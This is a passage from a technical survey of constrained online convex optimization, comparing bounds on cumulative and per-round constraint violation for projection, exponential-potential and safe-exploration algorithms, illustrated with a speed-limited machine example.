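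where $p_t$ is the distance in round $t$. For a fixed sum of the powers $p_t^{3/2}$, the plain sum of the distances is largest when they are all equal. By Hölder's inequality it is then at most $T^{1/3}\big(\sum_t p_t^{3/2}\big)^{2/3}$, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}[g_t(x_t)]_+ \le G\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \le 4GD\,T^{1/3}.$$

With $G = D = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 86. The corresponding bound for the exponential-potential algorithm is about 4,240.

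Both the perimeter and the area are needed. The perimeter alone limits only the sum of the squares $p_t^2$, which again gives a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$. The area does not limit cuts at a very sharp corner.

The argument uses nothing about the loss except that $x_t$ lies in $S_{t-1}$, so it would also hold for a learner that chose an arbitrary point of $S_{t-1}$ in every round. Balasundaram and colleagues point out that the argument treats each round separately, and conjecture that the algorithm's violation in two dimensions is constant.

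### A lower bound from shrinking spheres

The same researchers disproved their conjecture in July. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*, construct problems in any dimension $d \ge 2$ on which the algorithm's clipped sum is at least of order

$$T^{(d-1)/(2d)} .$$

In two dimensions, this is $T^{1/4}$.

The adversary starts with a ball and marks points on its surface. When the learner is at the first mark, the adversary imposes a linear constraint that cuts off a thin cap around it. The violation is proportional to the cap's depth, and the projection moves the learner onto the flat face left by the cut. Over the next few rounds, the losses lead the learner to the second mark, where the adversary cuts off another cap. The marks are far enough apart that no cap contains a neighbouring mark. Once the adversary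 has used all the marks, it continues on a slightly smaller sphere inside the first.

The radius shrinks from $R$ to $R/2$ in $T^{1/d}$ layers, so each cap has a depth of order $T^{-1/d}$. A thin cap is much wider than it is deep, and these have a width of order $T^{-1/(2d)}$. Each layer has room for about $T^{(d-1)/(2d)}$ of them. Multiplying the number of layers, the caps per layer and the depth gives

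$$T^{1/d}\cdot T^{(d-1)/(2d)}\cdot T^{-1/d} = T^{(d-1)/(2d)} .$$

The learner also has to reach each mark in time. Dividing $T$ rounds among the caps leaves about $T^{(d-1)/(2d)}$ rounds per cap. When the slopes are steepest, the learner's steps are at least of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, so in those rounds it can cover a distance of order $T^{-1/(2d)}$, which is just enough to reach the mark.

Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 rounds in two dimensions give 100 layers of 10 caps each. The learner has 10 rounds for each cap and violates the constraint by $GR/200$ per cap, for a total of $5GR$. The inner ball of radius $R/2$ satisfies every constraint, so this violation does not require the allowed set to become very small.

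The March and July papers describe slightly different algorithms. In the March paper, as in Vaze and Sinha's original, the learner projects its gradient step onto $S_{t-1}$ and then onto $S_t$. In the July paper, it projects directly onto $S_t$. The conjecture fails for both versions, because every gradient step in the July construction already ends inside $S_{t-1}$, so the additional projection would not move it. The upper bound of $T^{1/3}$ also holds for both, because both keep $x_t$ inside $S_{t-1}$.

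The sphere construction also explains the gap between $T^{1/4}$ and $T^{1/3}$. If the learner could jump to the next mark in a single round, the adversary could use $T$ caps of depth $T^{-2/3}$, for a total violation of order $T^{1/3}$. Any proof of a better bound must therefore use the step sizes, which limit how fast the learner moves.

### More than two dimensions

In higher dimensions, surface area and volume naturally replace perimeter and area, but Balasundaram and colleagues found that they give bounds worse than $\sqrt{T}$. This is hard to avoid because, in $d$ dimensions, the adversary could make the jumping learner's violation grow like $T^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$, which exceeds $\sqrt{T}$ when $d \geq 4$.

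A proof for higher dimensions has to follow the learner's path, and Sarkar and Sinha gave such a proof in May 2026. *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (Sarkar and Chakrabartty, 2026) reports that Sarkar and Sinha used the finite length of self-contracted paths to bound the projection algorithm's regret and clipped sum by order $\sqrt{T}$ in every dimension. When the losses are strongly convex, both are of order $\log T$. In each case, the violation bound has the same order as the combined length of all the learner's gradient steps.

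| Coordinates | Algorithm's violation, at least | Algorithm's violation, at most | A jumping learner's violation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | constant | constant |
| 2 | $T^{1/4}$ | $T^{1/3}$ | $T^{1/3}$ |
| 3 | $T^{1/3}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| 4 | $T^{3/8}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/5}$ |
| 10 | $T^{9/20}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{9/11}$ |

The lower bounds in the table are for worst-case problems and apply only to learners of the stated kind, so a different algorithm could do better. The best known lower bound on violation for general algorithms at regret $\sqrt{T}$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$.

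The result for strongly convex losses greatly improves on Sinha and Vaze's violation bound of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. For general losses, the improvement removes only the logarithmic factor, and the bound's constant can grow as fast as $d^{d/2}$, which is 100,000 for ten coordinates. The bound for the exponential-potential algorithm does not depend on $d$.

### Following the sets with little movement

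In September 2026 Sarkar and Chakrabartty reduced the dimension factor to $\rho$, which is of order $\sqrt{d\log d}$, or roughly 5 for ten coordinates. They replaced the projected gradient step with a method from nested convex-body chasing. In that problem, a player sees a shrinking series of convex sets and must move to a point in each one while travelling as little as possible. The best known strategies travel at most $\rho$ times as far as a player who knew all the sets in advance. Such a player could go straight to a point in the last set, a distance of at most $D$, so these strategies travel at most $\rho D$ in total for any number of sets.

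In each round $t$, the learner plays $z_{t-1}$ and then computes a point $z_t$ in $S_t$. Since $z_t$ satisfies the constraint from round $t$, the violation in that round is at most $G$ times the distance between $z_{t-1}$ and $z_t$. The clipped sum is therefore at most $G$ times the total distance travelled, $P$.

Chasing alone ignores the losses, so the learner checks each point that the chasing strategy proposes. It computes

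$$v_t = \min_{x \in S_t}\Big\{\frac{\lambda}{2}\|x - z_0\|^2 + \sum_{s=1}^{t} f_s(x)\Big\},$$

where $z_0$ is the starting point and $\lambda$ is a constant. If accepting the proposal keeps the total loss of the points $z_1, \dots, z_t$ at or below $v_t$, the learner accepts it. Otherwise it moves to the decision that attains the minimum and restarts the chasing strategy there.

Long moves of this kind have to be rare. The quadratic term makes a decision at distance $\delta$ from the old minimum worse by at least $\lambda\delta^2/2$ at the time of the last restart. The proposals can make up for this by at most $G\rho\delta$ per round. So it takes at least $\lambda\delta/(2G\rho)$ rounds before the learner restarts at distance $\delta$. Adding up all restarts gives

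$$P \le \rho D + \frac{2G\rho^2 T}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{Regret}_T \le \frac{\lambda D^2}{2} + GP .$$

With $\lambda = 2G\rho\sqrt{T}/D$, regret and the clipped sum are both of order $GD\rho\sqrt{T}$. Multiplying this $\lambda$ by $\rho$ lowers the bound on the clipped sum to $GD(\sqrt{T} + \rho)$ but raises the regret to order $GD\rho^2\sqrt{T}$. The $\sqrt{T}$ term in the new clipped-sum bound no longer depends on the dimension.

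The inequalities hold for every positive $\lambda$, so they also give the tradeoff between regret and violation that Sinha and Vaze found in 2025. Choosing $\lambda = 2G\rho^2T^{\beta}/D$ with $\beta$ between $1/2$ and 1 makes the violation at most $GD(T^{1-\beta} + \rho)$ and the regret of order $GD\rho^2T^{\beta}$. The learner no longer needs a grid of $T^d$ points to achieve this tradeoff. For strongly convex losses, a version without the quadratic term has regret and violation of order $\log T$, with a factor roughly proportional to $d$.

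### The cost of remembering every constraint

All these geometric methods require the learner to store the constraints. For the machine, it only needs to store the lowest limit so far, and for parallel boxes, two numbers per coordinate. But in general, $S_t$ is the intersection of $t$ different sets, and the learner has to project onto it in every round. By round 10,000, it may be solving an optimization problem with 10,000 constraints. The comparison table of Balasundaram and colleagues understates this work. It lists one projection onto $\mathcal{X}$ per round, the same as for the exponential-potential algorithm, but the geometric algorithm projects onto $S_t$.

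The learner also needs to know each constraint function everywhere, or at least the set of points it allows, whereas the exponential-potential algorithm uses only the function's value and gradient at the point played. Sarkar and Chakrabartty's method is even more demanding because it minimizes the sum of all past losses over $S_t$ exactly and also runs the chasing strategy. They leave open whether projections or gradients alone could give the same dependence on the dimension.

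Storing every constraint also means that a single round can restrict the learner permanently. Suppose the machine's limit is 0 in one round and 0.5 in all the others. From that round on, $S_t$ contains only the speed 0, so the machine never runs again. The regret bound still holds, because the comparator's speed must also be 0. The exponential-potential algorithm only adds that round's violation to its running total and then responds to the later limits.

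One wrongly recorded limit would have the same lasting effect. If no decision satisfies every constraint, the projection algorithm fails completely. In the earlier example where a coin toss decides whether the machine should have run slowly or fast, $S_t$ is empty once both results have occurred, so the learner has nothing to project onto.

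## When can the violations happen, and how large can each one be?

Suppose a theorem limits the clipped sum to $V$. If $N$ rounds each have a violation of at least $\varepsilon$, those rounds alone contribute at least $N\varepsilon$, so

$$N \le \frac{V}{\varepsilon}.$$

The theorem implies nothing more about single rounds. The violations can come in any order and at any time.

Suppose $G = D = 1$. Then no violation can exceed 1, because some decision within distance 1 satisfies the constraint. We call a violation of 1 full-size. Sinha and Vaze give $V = 4\ln(2(1+2T))\sqrt{T}$ for the exponential-potential algorithm, and Balasundaram and colleagues give $V = 4T^{1/3}$ for the projection algorithm in two dimensions.

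| Rounds | Full-size violations allowed, exponential potential | Share of rounds | Full-size violations allowed, projection in two dimensions | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,239 | 42% | 86 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 60,800 | 6.1% | 400 | 0.04% |
| 100,000,000 | 792,000 | 0.8% | 1,857 | 0.002% |

As the horizon grows, the number of bad rounds rises but their share falls. Smaller violations can be more frequent. Over 10,000 rounds, the first bound allows a violation of 0.42 in every round. If the horizon is shorter than about 1,100 rounds, it allows a full-size violation in every round.

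These numbers are upper limits, and a typical run may stay far below them. In Sinha and Vaze's fraud experiment, only fraudulent transactions could violate the constraint, so violations occurred in at most 492 of 284,807 rounds, and the data determined which rounds those were. The size of each violation had no such limit. A fraudulent transaction that the network gave a 0.1% probability of being fraud added 6.9 to the total, about as much as ten that it gave 50%.

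The machine with limit 0.5 comes much closer to the ceiling. Under the exponential-potential algorithm, it ran at full speed for about 4,240 of its 10,000 rounds. With a planned horizon of a million rounds, it would run at full speed for the first 60,800, because a longer horizon makes the penalty grow more slowly.

### The same total at different times

The learner reaches a clipped sum of 100 in 10,000 rounds if it violates the constraint by 0.01 in every round, by 1 in each of the first 100 rounds, or by 1 in each of the last 100. The table compares these three cases under three kinds of guarantee, with all constants set to 1.

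| Guarantee | 0.01 in every round | 1 in the first 100 rounds | 1 in the last 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final total at most $\sqrt{T}$ | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Total by every round $t$ at most $\sqrt{t}$ | allowed | excluded | allowed |
| Total over any $L$ consecutive rounds at most $\sqrt{L}$ | allowed | excluded | excluded |

An anytime bound, which holds at every round $t$, rules out the early burst at round 2, when the total violation is 2 and the limit is 1.4. It still allows the late burst, because a learner with no violation in the first 9,900 rounds can violate the constraint fully in each of the last 100 without exceeding the limit.

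Only the third guarantee limits how concentrated the violations are. It still allows 100 full-size violations over the 10,000 rounds if they are 101 rounds apart.

An interval bound can rule out a late burst of violations only if it is smaller for shorter intervals. Sinha and Vaze's bound of order $\sqrt{ST}$ on their interval measure is the same for ten rounds as for ten thousand, so it allows such a burst.

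### What anytime bounds cover

Sinha and Vaze's Theorem 1 bounds the total violation only at the final round, while their theorem for strongly convex losses bounds the clipped sum at order $\sqrt{t\log T}$ by every round $t$. Sarkar and Sinha prove the anytime bound for general convex losses.

The constants in the anytime bound are large. With $G = D = 1$, the bound stays above $t$, the largest possible total violation, for about 4 million rounds. The large constants partly reflect how the algorithm behaves. If the machine follows the anytime algorithm with the theorem's parameters, the weight on violation takes more than a million rounds to exceed 1, and the machine runs at full speed until then. The version with a known horizon of 10,000 rounds slows the machine after 4,240 rounds. Sarkar and Sinha's simulations favoured the anytime algorithm, so the machine may be an unusually bad case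 for it, but the theorem does not rule such cases out.

Sarkar and Sinha also remark that the parameter $\lambda_t$ can depend on the slopes of the clipped constraints at the decisions played, instead of on the number of rounds. A clipped constraint has zero slope where the learner strictly satisfies it, so those rounds no longer loosen the bound. If the learner has violated constraints in $N$ rounds so far, the bound on total violation is then of order $\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors in $t$.

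This limits the average size of $N$ violations to at most order $1/\sqrt{N}$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, it also rules out the late burst, because 100 violations can then add up to at most 10. A long series of tiny violations would still allow a burst afterwards, because it would increase $N$ and therefore the permitted total.

### Constant bounds

A bound that does not grow with $T$ excludes a full-size violation only if the constant is below $GD$.

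For decisions on a line, the projection algorithm's clipped sum is at most $GD$. Suppose the machine may run at any speed for 9,999 rounds and then has a speed limit of 0 in the last round. It is running at full speed when the limit arrives, so it violates the constraint by 1 in that round. The total violation still meets the bound, and the regret bound also holds.

For the machine with limit 0.5, Yu and Neely's constant bound for a fixed constraint is 8, and a single violation can be at most 0.5. The bound therefore allows 16 violations of the largest size, or more if slack offsets some of them, because it applies to the signed sum.

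No algorithm can get the constant below $GD/2$ when an adversary chooses the constraints. Wherever the learner is, some point $z$ of the decision set is at least $D/2$ away, since otherwise the set's diameter would be less than $D$. An adversary can allow every decision until round $t-1$ and then reveal

$$g_t(x) = G\,\|x - z\|,$$

which allows only $z$. The learner's violation in round $t$ is at least $GD/2$. The adversary is free to choose $t$, so good behaviour in the first million rounds gives no protection in the next one. Any guarantee that violations shrink over time has to limit how suddenly the constraints can change.

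### Drift and jumps

With a fixed constraint, the violation changes only when the decision moves. If the decision moves by at most $D/\sqrt{T}$ per round, the violation can grow by at most $GD/\sqrt{T}$ per round. A learner that starts inside the allowed set then needs at least $\sqrt{T}$ rounds to reach a full-size violation of $GD$, and it violates the constraint in each of the last $\sqrt{T}$ of them. With 10,000 rounds and $G = D = 1$, a violation of 0.5 is the last of at least 50 consecutive violations.

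Such runs are expensive, which gives a limit on each violation. On the way up to a violation of size $v$, the learner accumulates at least $v^2\sqrt{T}/(2GD)$. This cannot exceed the total $V$, so

$$v \le \sqrt{\frac{2GDV}{\sqrt{T}}}.$$

If $V$ is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the limit on $v$ is a constant and may be useless. But Yi and colleagues' method has a clipped sum of order $T^{1/4}$, and any step that increases its violation has length at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the method starts inside the allowed set, its largest violation is therefore at most of order $T^{-1/8}$. This bound shrinks slowly, from about 0.45 for 10,000 rounds to 0.14 for 100 million if the other constants are 1.

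When constraints change, the violation can jump from zero to a large value in one round, however small the learner's steps are. The jumps are small and regular in Balasundaram and colleagues' July construction against the projection algorithm, which produces about $T^{3/4}$ violations of order $T^{-1/2}$ in two dimensions.

Slowly changing constraints fall between these two cases. The dual variable in a primal-dual method can overshoot when the constraint shifts, which starts the swings that the machine showed under a price. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* prevents this by capping the dual step size in inverse proportion to $\delta$, a limit on how much the constraint changes per round. The clipped sum is then of order

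$$\sqrt{T\delta} + T\delta .$$

Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is 2 when $\delta = 0.0001$ and 110 when $\delta = 0.01$. So the bound stays constant only if the total change over the whole game does too.

### A limit that holds in every round

In *Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints*, Kolev, Martius and Muehlebach (2023) proved a bound on each violation instead of the total. Their algorithm keeps regret at order $\sqrt{T}$, and its violation in every round $t$ is at most $c/\sqrt{t}$. The learner sees only the values and slopes of the constraints it is currently violating.

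In each round it chooses a direction of movement $v_t$, called a velocity. The velocity should be as close as possible to the downhill direction of the loss, $-\nabla f_t(x_t)$, but every violated constraint $g_i$ imposes a condition on it:

$$\langle \nabla g_i(x_t), v_t\rangle \le -\alpha\, g_i(x_t).$$

The learner then moves to $x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta_t v_t$ with $\eta_t = 1/(\alpha\sqrt{t})$. To first order, this step reduces each violation by at least a fraction $\alpha\eta_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$.

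The approximation has an error because a straight step does not follow a curved boundary. The error is proportional to the square of the step, so it is of order $1/t$. The violation therefore follows, for some constant $C$,

$$g_i(x_{t+1}) \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}\Big)\, g_i(x_t) + \frac{C}{t}.$$

When the violation is around $C/\sqrt{t}$, the amount removed equals the amount added. The learner can also start violating a constraint it had satisfied, but one step can exceed that constraint by at most order $1/\sqrt{t}$. Every violation therefore stays below $c/\sqrt{t}$.

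For the machine with a fixed limit of 0.5, the algorithm ignores the loss and only reduces the excess while the speed is too high. Starting from 0.2, the speed jumps to 0.7 and then falls toward the limit, with excesses of 0.2, 0.059, 0.025, 0.012 and so on. It never gets back down to the limit, so every round after the first violates the constraint, but the clipped sum is only about 0.31 for any horizon.

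Less favourable problems can have long runs of more noticeable violations. At round 10,000, the guaranteed reduction is 1% per round, so halving a violation can take 69 rounds even with no new error, and at round one million it can take 693.

A bound of $c/\sqrt{t}$ on the violation in each round $t$ is stronger than the other guarantees so far. It implies a total violation of at most $2c\sqrt{t}$ by round $t$, and at most $2c\sqrt{L}$ over any $L$ consecutive rounds. The bound is even smaller for late intervals. For the machine with a fixed limit, the theorem gives $c = 4$, so the total violation over the 100 rounds after round 10,000 is at most 4.

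### What has to change slowly

For changing constraints, Kolev and colleagues require consecutive constraint functions to differ by at most order $1/t$. This excludes the sudden change that defeats every learner, but the constraint can still eventually move arbitrarily far from where it started, because the sum of $1/t$ grows like $\ln t$.

They also require later allowed sets to stay on the allowed side of every line (or plane) that the algorithm drew through an earlier violating decision. In the machine example, the limit may never rise above a speed at which the learner has already violated it. In return, the comparator has to satisfy only the latest constraint instead of every constraint so far.

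The constants are also much larger when constraints change. For the machine, the limit on a single violation drops below 0.5 after 64 rounds if the constraint is fixed, but only after about 70,000 rounds if it changes.

A running average of the constraints, for example, meets the $1/t$ condition because the newest constraint has a weight of only $1/t$. But the guarantee then applies to the average. If a machine's limit alternates between two values, running the machine at their average can still break the actual limit in half the rounds.

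Kolev and colleagues tested the algorithm on averaged constraints of this kind. Two players, each with 100 options, shared ten resources for 4,000 rounds in five random versions of the game. The largest violation shrank at about the predicted rate. The share of constraints violated fell quickly at first, then levelled off at 20%.

If the constraint is fixed, the limit on each violation can be of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ from the first round. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025) proves this and the same regret bound as gradient descent with full projections. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, each violation is then at most 0.01, compared with 0.22 under Yuan and Lamperski's limit of order $T^{-1/6}$.

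### Counting violations of each size

When constraints can change suddenly, no algorithm can guarantee that the next violation will be small, but it may still be possible to limit the total number of large violations.

A sublinear total does not guarantee that large violations eventually stop. A learner with full-size violations in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a total of at most $\sqrt{t}$ by every round $t$, but its violations continue forever. Sublinear regret has the same problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions change its environment. *Unifying PAC and Regret (2017)* proposed a stricter standard, Uniform-PAC (short for "probably approximately correct"). It requires that, with high probability and for all $\varepsilon > 0$ at once, the number of episodes with an error above $\varepsilon$ is at most a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

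It matters that one algorithm satisfies this for all $\varepsilon$ at once, because an older kind of guarantee, which fixes $\varepsilon$ in advance, allows an error of $\varepsilon/2$ in every episode. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) extends the standard to constraints by also counting the episodes whose violation exceeds $\varepsilon$. That paper measures violation as an expected value for the agent's strategy, so a strategy with no violation by this measure can still violate the constraint in individual episodes.

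The two-dimensional analysis of the projection algorithm contains a count of the same kind, with no failure probability. The area-and-perimeter argument limits the sum of the projection distances, each raised to the power 3/2, to about $6.66\,D^{3/2}$, however large $T$ is. A violation of $\varepsilon$ requires a distance of at least $\varepsilon/G$, so the number of violations of size $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

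$$6.66\left(\frac{GD}{\varepsilon}\right)^{3/2}$$

for any horizon. With $G = D = 1$, there can be at most 6 full-size violations, 210 of at least 0.1, and 6,664 of at least 0.01. Dividing the total by $\varepsilon$ had allowed 400 full-size violations in a million rounds and 1,857 in 100 million.

The exponent 3/2 cannot be improved for this algorithm. The July construction has about $T^{3/4}$ violations of order $T^{-1/2}$. Since $T^{3/4} = (T^{-1/2})^{-3/2}$, this matches the upper bound on the number of violations up to a constant factor, even though the total violation is only of order $T^{1/4}$.

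Applying Hölder's inequality to $L$ consecutive rounds instead of all $T$ shows that their violations add up to at most $4GD\,L^{1/3}$, wherever the interval starts. For 100 rounds this is about $19GD$, which rules out the late burst. The bounds still allow the six full-size violations to occur in consecutive rounds, at any point in the game.

### Many learners at once

A bound on total violation applies to each learner separately. If 100 learners each run the exponential-potential algorithm for 10,000 rounds, each may accumulate a violation of up to 4,239, so their combined violation may reach about 424,000. A single learner that makes the same million decisions in sequence may accumulate only up to 60,800, about a seventh as much.

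Splitting the rounds among several learners raises the total allowed violation because a sublinear bound rises steeply at first and then flattens, and every new learner starts on the steep part. If the bound grows like $T^a$, splitting the rounds among $N$ learners multiplies the total by $N^{1-a}$. With 100 learners, this factor would be 10 for $\sqrt{T}$, but the logarithm reduces it to 7. For the bound of $4T^{1/3}$ the factor is about 22, since 100 learners may reach 8,600 and one learner 400. For a constant bound it is 100. The more slowly the bound grows, the larger the relative increase from splitting, although the totals are much smaller.

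Sharing one learner among 100 machines that run in parallel does not lower the allowance. If the learner sets the same speed for all of them and updates 10,000 times, each violation occurs on 100 machines at once, so the allowance is again 424,000. The lower figure requires a million successive rounds, with the learner receiving the result of each decision before it makes the next.

Parallel learners can also violate the constraint at the same time. If 100 machines start together under the exponential-potential algorithm with a limit of 0.5, all of them exceed the limit until about round 4,240. By then their combined violation is about 212,000, whereas a single machine with a million-round horizon has accumulated about 30,400 when it begins to slow. Restarting a learner has the same effect on the total as splitting the rounds among parallel learners. A machine that restarts its learner every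 10,000 rounds runs at full speed for the first 4,240 rounds of each run, and it does this 100 times in a million rounds.

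## Can a learner satisfy the constraints in every round?

A learner cannot satisfy the constraints in every round without knowing something about them in advance. By the argument from the previous section, an adversary who sees the learner's decision can force a violation of at least $GD/2$ in any round it chooses. Choosing at random doesn't help. Suppose the decisions are the numbers from 0 to $D$, and after the learner chooses $x$, a coin toss determines whether 0 or $D$ is the only allowed decision. The violation is then $Gx$ or $G(D-x)$, so the average violation is $GD/2$ for every $x$.

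Balasundaram and colleagues say they measure total violation because of this order of events. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* adds that a learner cannot satisfy the constraints in every round if some round has no allowed decision.

Even when the constraint is fixed, the learner may violate it in round 1, before it has any information about the constraint. Results that guarantee no violation in any round therefore assume some prior knowledge. Nearly all of them assume that the learner knows one safe decision. If the constraint is fixed but unknown, they usually also assume that the learner knows its form, for instance that it is linear, and can therefore use measurements at safe decisions to learn about decisions it has never tried. If the constraint changes, they assume that the learner knows a limit on how much it can change per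 round.

### Learning a fixed limit from the safe side

Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, gave the first such result for arbitrary convex losses. The constraint is $a \cdot x \le b$, where the learner knows $b$ but not the vector $a$. After each decision it receives a noisy measurement of $a \cdot x_t$. It also knows a safe decision $x^s$, the constraint value there, and a bound $S$ on the length of $a$. (With several constraints, it does the following for each one.) The method has four steps:

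1. For the first $T_0$ rounds, play small random variations on $x^s$. The known margin at $x^s$ and the bound $S$ determine how large they can be without any risk of a violation.
2. Estimate $a$ from the measurements by least squares. Call the estimate $\hat a$.
3. Build a confidence set around $\hat a$ that contains the true $a$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
4. For the remaining rounds, run projected gradient descent on the decisions that would satisfy the constraint for *every* vector in the confidence set.

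The set in step 4 is called the pessimistic safe set. It has a convenient formula,

$$\hat a \cdot x + \beta\,\|x\|_{V^{-1}} \le b,$$

where $\beta$ sets the confidence level. The norm $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$ is small in directions where the learner has taken many informative measurements and large in directions it has hardly tried. If the confidence set contains the truth, the pessimistic set lies inside the true allowed set, so gradient descent can't leave the latter.

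For a version with numbers, let the machine produce $a$ units of heat per unit of speed, and let heat above 0.5 be a violation. The true $a$ is 1, so the speed limit is 0.5 as usual, but the learner knows only that $a$ is at most 2. Any speed up to $0.5/2 = 0.25$ is therefore safe from the start. The learner runs at 0.25 for 100 rounds and measures the heat each time, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The standard error of its estimate is

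$$\frac{0.1}{0.25\sqrt{100}} = 0.04 .$$

If the estimate is exactly right, the confidence interval for $a$ runs from 0.88 to 1.12, which is three standard errors on either side. The highest speed that is safe for every value in that interval is $0.5/1.12$, or about 0.446.

### What the safety margin costs

The machine now runs at 0.446 instead of 0.5, and it ran at 0.25 during the test. A longer test makes the final margin smaller but adds more regret during the test. The regret over 10,000 rounds with the loss $-x$, again assuming a perfect estimate, is as follows.

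| Test rounds | Speed afterwards | Regret during the test | Regret afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.446 | 25 | 530 | 555 |
| 500 | 0.475 | 125 | 242 | 367 |
| 2,500 | 0.488 | 625 | 88 | 713 |

If the test lasts $n$ rounds, the first part of the regret grows like $n$ and the second like $T/\sqrt{n}$. The two balance when $n$ is of order $T^{2/3}$, which makes the total of order $T^{2/3}$ as well. This matches Chaudhary and Kalathil's regret bound up to logarithmic factors. A learner that knows the constraint has a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$.

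The margin doesn't always worsen performance this much. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, had earlier studied the problem with a linear loss whose coefficients are unknown but fixed. Their learner observes only its own noisy loss, not the constraint value, but the constraint depends on the same unknown coefficients. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, also starts with random safe decisions. It then updates the confidence set every round and plays the decision in the pessimistic set that has the lowest possible loss under any coefficients in the confidence set.

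Without a safety constraint, this optimism guarantees that the learner never expects to do worse than the best decision. When there is a constraint, the best decision may then lie outside the pessimistic set, and the learner incurs extra regret, which Amani and colleagues call the "regret of safety". The regret bound depends on the safety gap $\Delta$, the slack that the best allowed decision leaves in the constraint. If $\Delta$ is positive and the learner knows it, an exploration phase of order $\log T$ is enough to bring the best decision inside the pessimistic set and keep it there, and regret is of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. If $\Delta$ is zero or unknown, the bound is of order $T^{2/3}\log T$.

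In the heat example, if the machine's own top speed were 0.4, the best decision would produce 0.4 units of heat, leaving a gap of 0.1. About 24 test rounds would then narrow the interval enough to show that speed 0.4 is safe, and from then on the constraint would add no regret. With a top speed of 0.45, the gap is 0.05 and the test takes about 117 rounds. In general, the number of test rounds needed grows like $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap.

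With a linear loss, though, the gap is positive, and the good rate applies, only when the best decision would be the same without the constraint. The machine with top speed 1 therefore gets the poor rate. Amani and colleagues left open whether $T^{2/3}$ could be improved in that case. In answer, *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) states that a modified version of its own algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ in their setting.

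### Exploring without a separate test phase

The fixed test is wasteful for the machine. At speed 0.446 every round is also a measurement, and a better one than at 0.25, because the same noise matters less when there is more heat. A learner that keeps updating its interval loses roughly $0.3/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, or about 60 over 10,000 rounds. (It needs somewhat wider intervals, since it now relies on thousands of them instead of one, and doubling the width roughly doubles the loss.)

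This can fail with more than one coordinate, because a decision gives information mainly about its own direction. If later losses are lower in a direction the learner has hardly tried, the pessimistic set is still small there. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024), in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, solve this by keeping an optimistic set alongside the pessimistic one. The optimistic set contains every decision that satisfies the constraint for *at least one* vector in the confidence set, so it includes every decision that is truly allowed. The learner uses an ordinary online algorithm to pick a decision from the optimistic set, then shrinks it toward the safe decision at the origin until it lies in the pessimistic set.

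For the machine with the interval from 0.88 to 1.12, the optimistic set reaches up to 0.568. The learner scales a proposal of 0.568 by a factor of 0.79, to 0.446. Scaling keeps the direction of the proposal, whereas projecting onto the pessimistic set could change it. The learner therefore takes measurements in the direction that the online algorithm proposed, and the safe set grows in that direction. For decisions with $d$ coordinates, regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. The assumptions are the same as Chaudhary and Kalathil's, and so is the guarantee of no violation with high probability.

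The optimistic set need not be convex, and the online algorithms that can handle nonconvex sets are often slow. Hutchinson and colleagues also give a version that needs only $2d$ convex projections per round, with regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$.

### Counting measurements instead of regret

*Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) instead studies how many measurements a learner needs to find one good decision safely. Its intended uses include choosing a therapy, where a bad trial harms a patient. The loss is a single fixed function whose gradient the learner knows, but the learner does not know the linear constraints, including the limit $b$.

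In iteration $t$, Safe Frank-Wolfe measures the constraints at points around the current decision and updates its estimate of the allowed set. It then finds the point in that set that is best according to the current gradient and moves a fraction $1/(t+2)$ of the way there. This small step keeps the method safe because, if the estimated boundaries did not change, the slack in each constraint could shrink no faster than in proportion to $1/t$. Taking on the order of $t^2(\ln t)^2$ measurements by iteration $t$ makes the estimation error shrink slightly faster than that, so the decision never gets too close to a boundary for the learner to tell which side it is on.

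All decisions are then feasible with probability at least $1-\delta$, and getting within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ measurements, up to logarithmic factors. For the two-dimensional version of the test problem, the formula gives about 158,000 measurements for 15 iterations. A variant that measures only until it can verify that the next step is safe needed far fewer.

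The guarantee covers the decisions but not the nearby points where the learner takes measurements, which may lie slightly outside the allowed set. If measuring there is also dangerous, the learner has to tighten the constraints by an amount proportional to the distance between the decisions and those points.

### When a safe learner is stuck

In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) study what makes safe learning possible for any set of actions and any class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate constraint functions. They assume two subroutines, which they call oracles. The regression oracle predicts constraint values with a small total squared error $R$. The learning oracle ignores safety and picks actions with low regret $L$ from a set that changes every round.

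Each round, the learner keeps the functions in $\mathcal{F}$ that fit the predictions so far, and forms the optimistic and pessimistic sets from them. The learning oracle recommends an action $\tilde a_t$ from the optimistic set, and a mapping replaces it with an action $a_t$ from the pessimistic set. (Both may be random.) The difficulty of the problem is in this replacement, and Sridharan and Yoo measure it by

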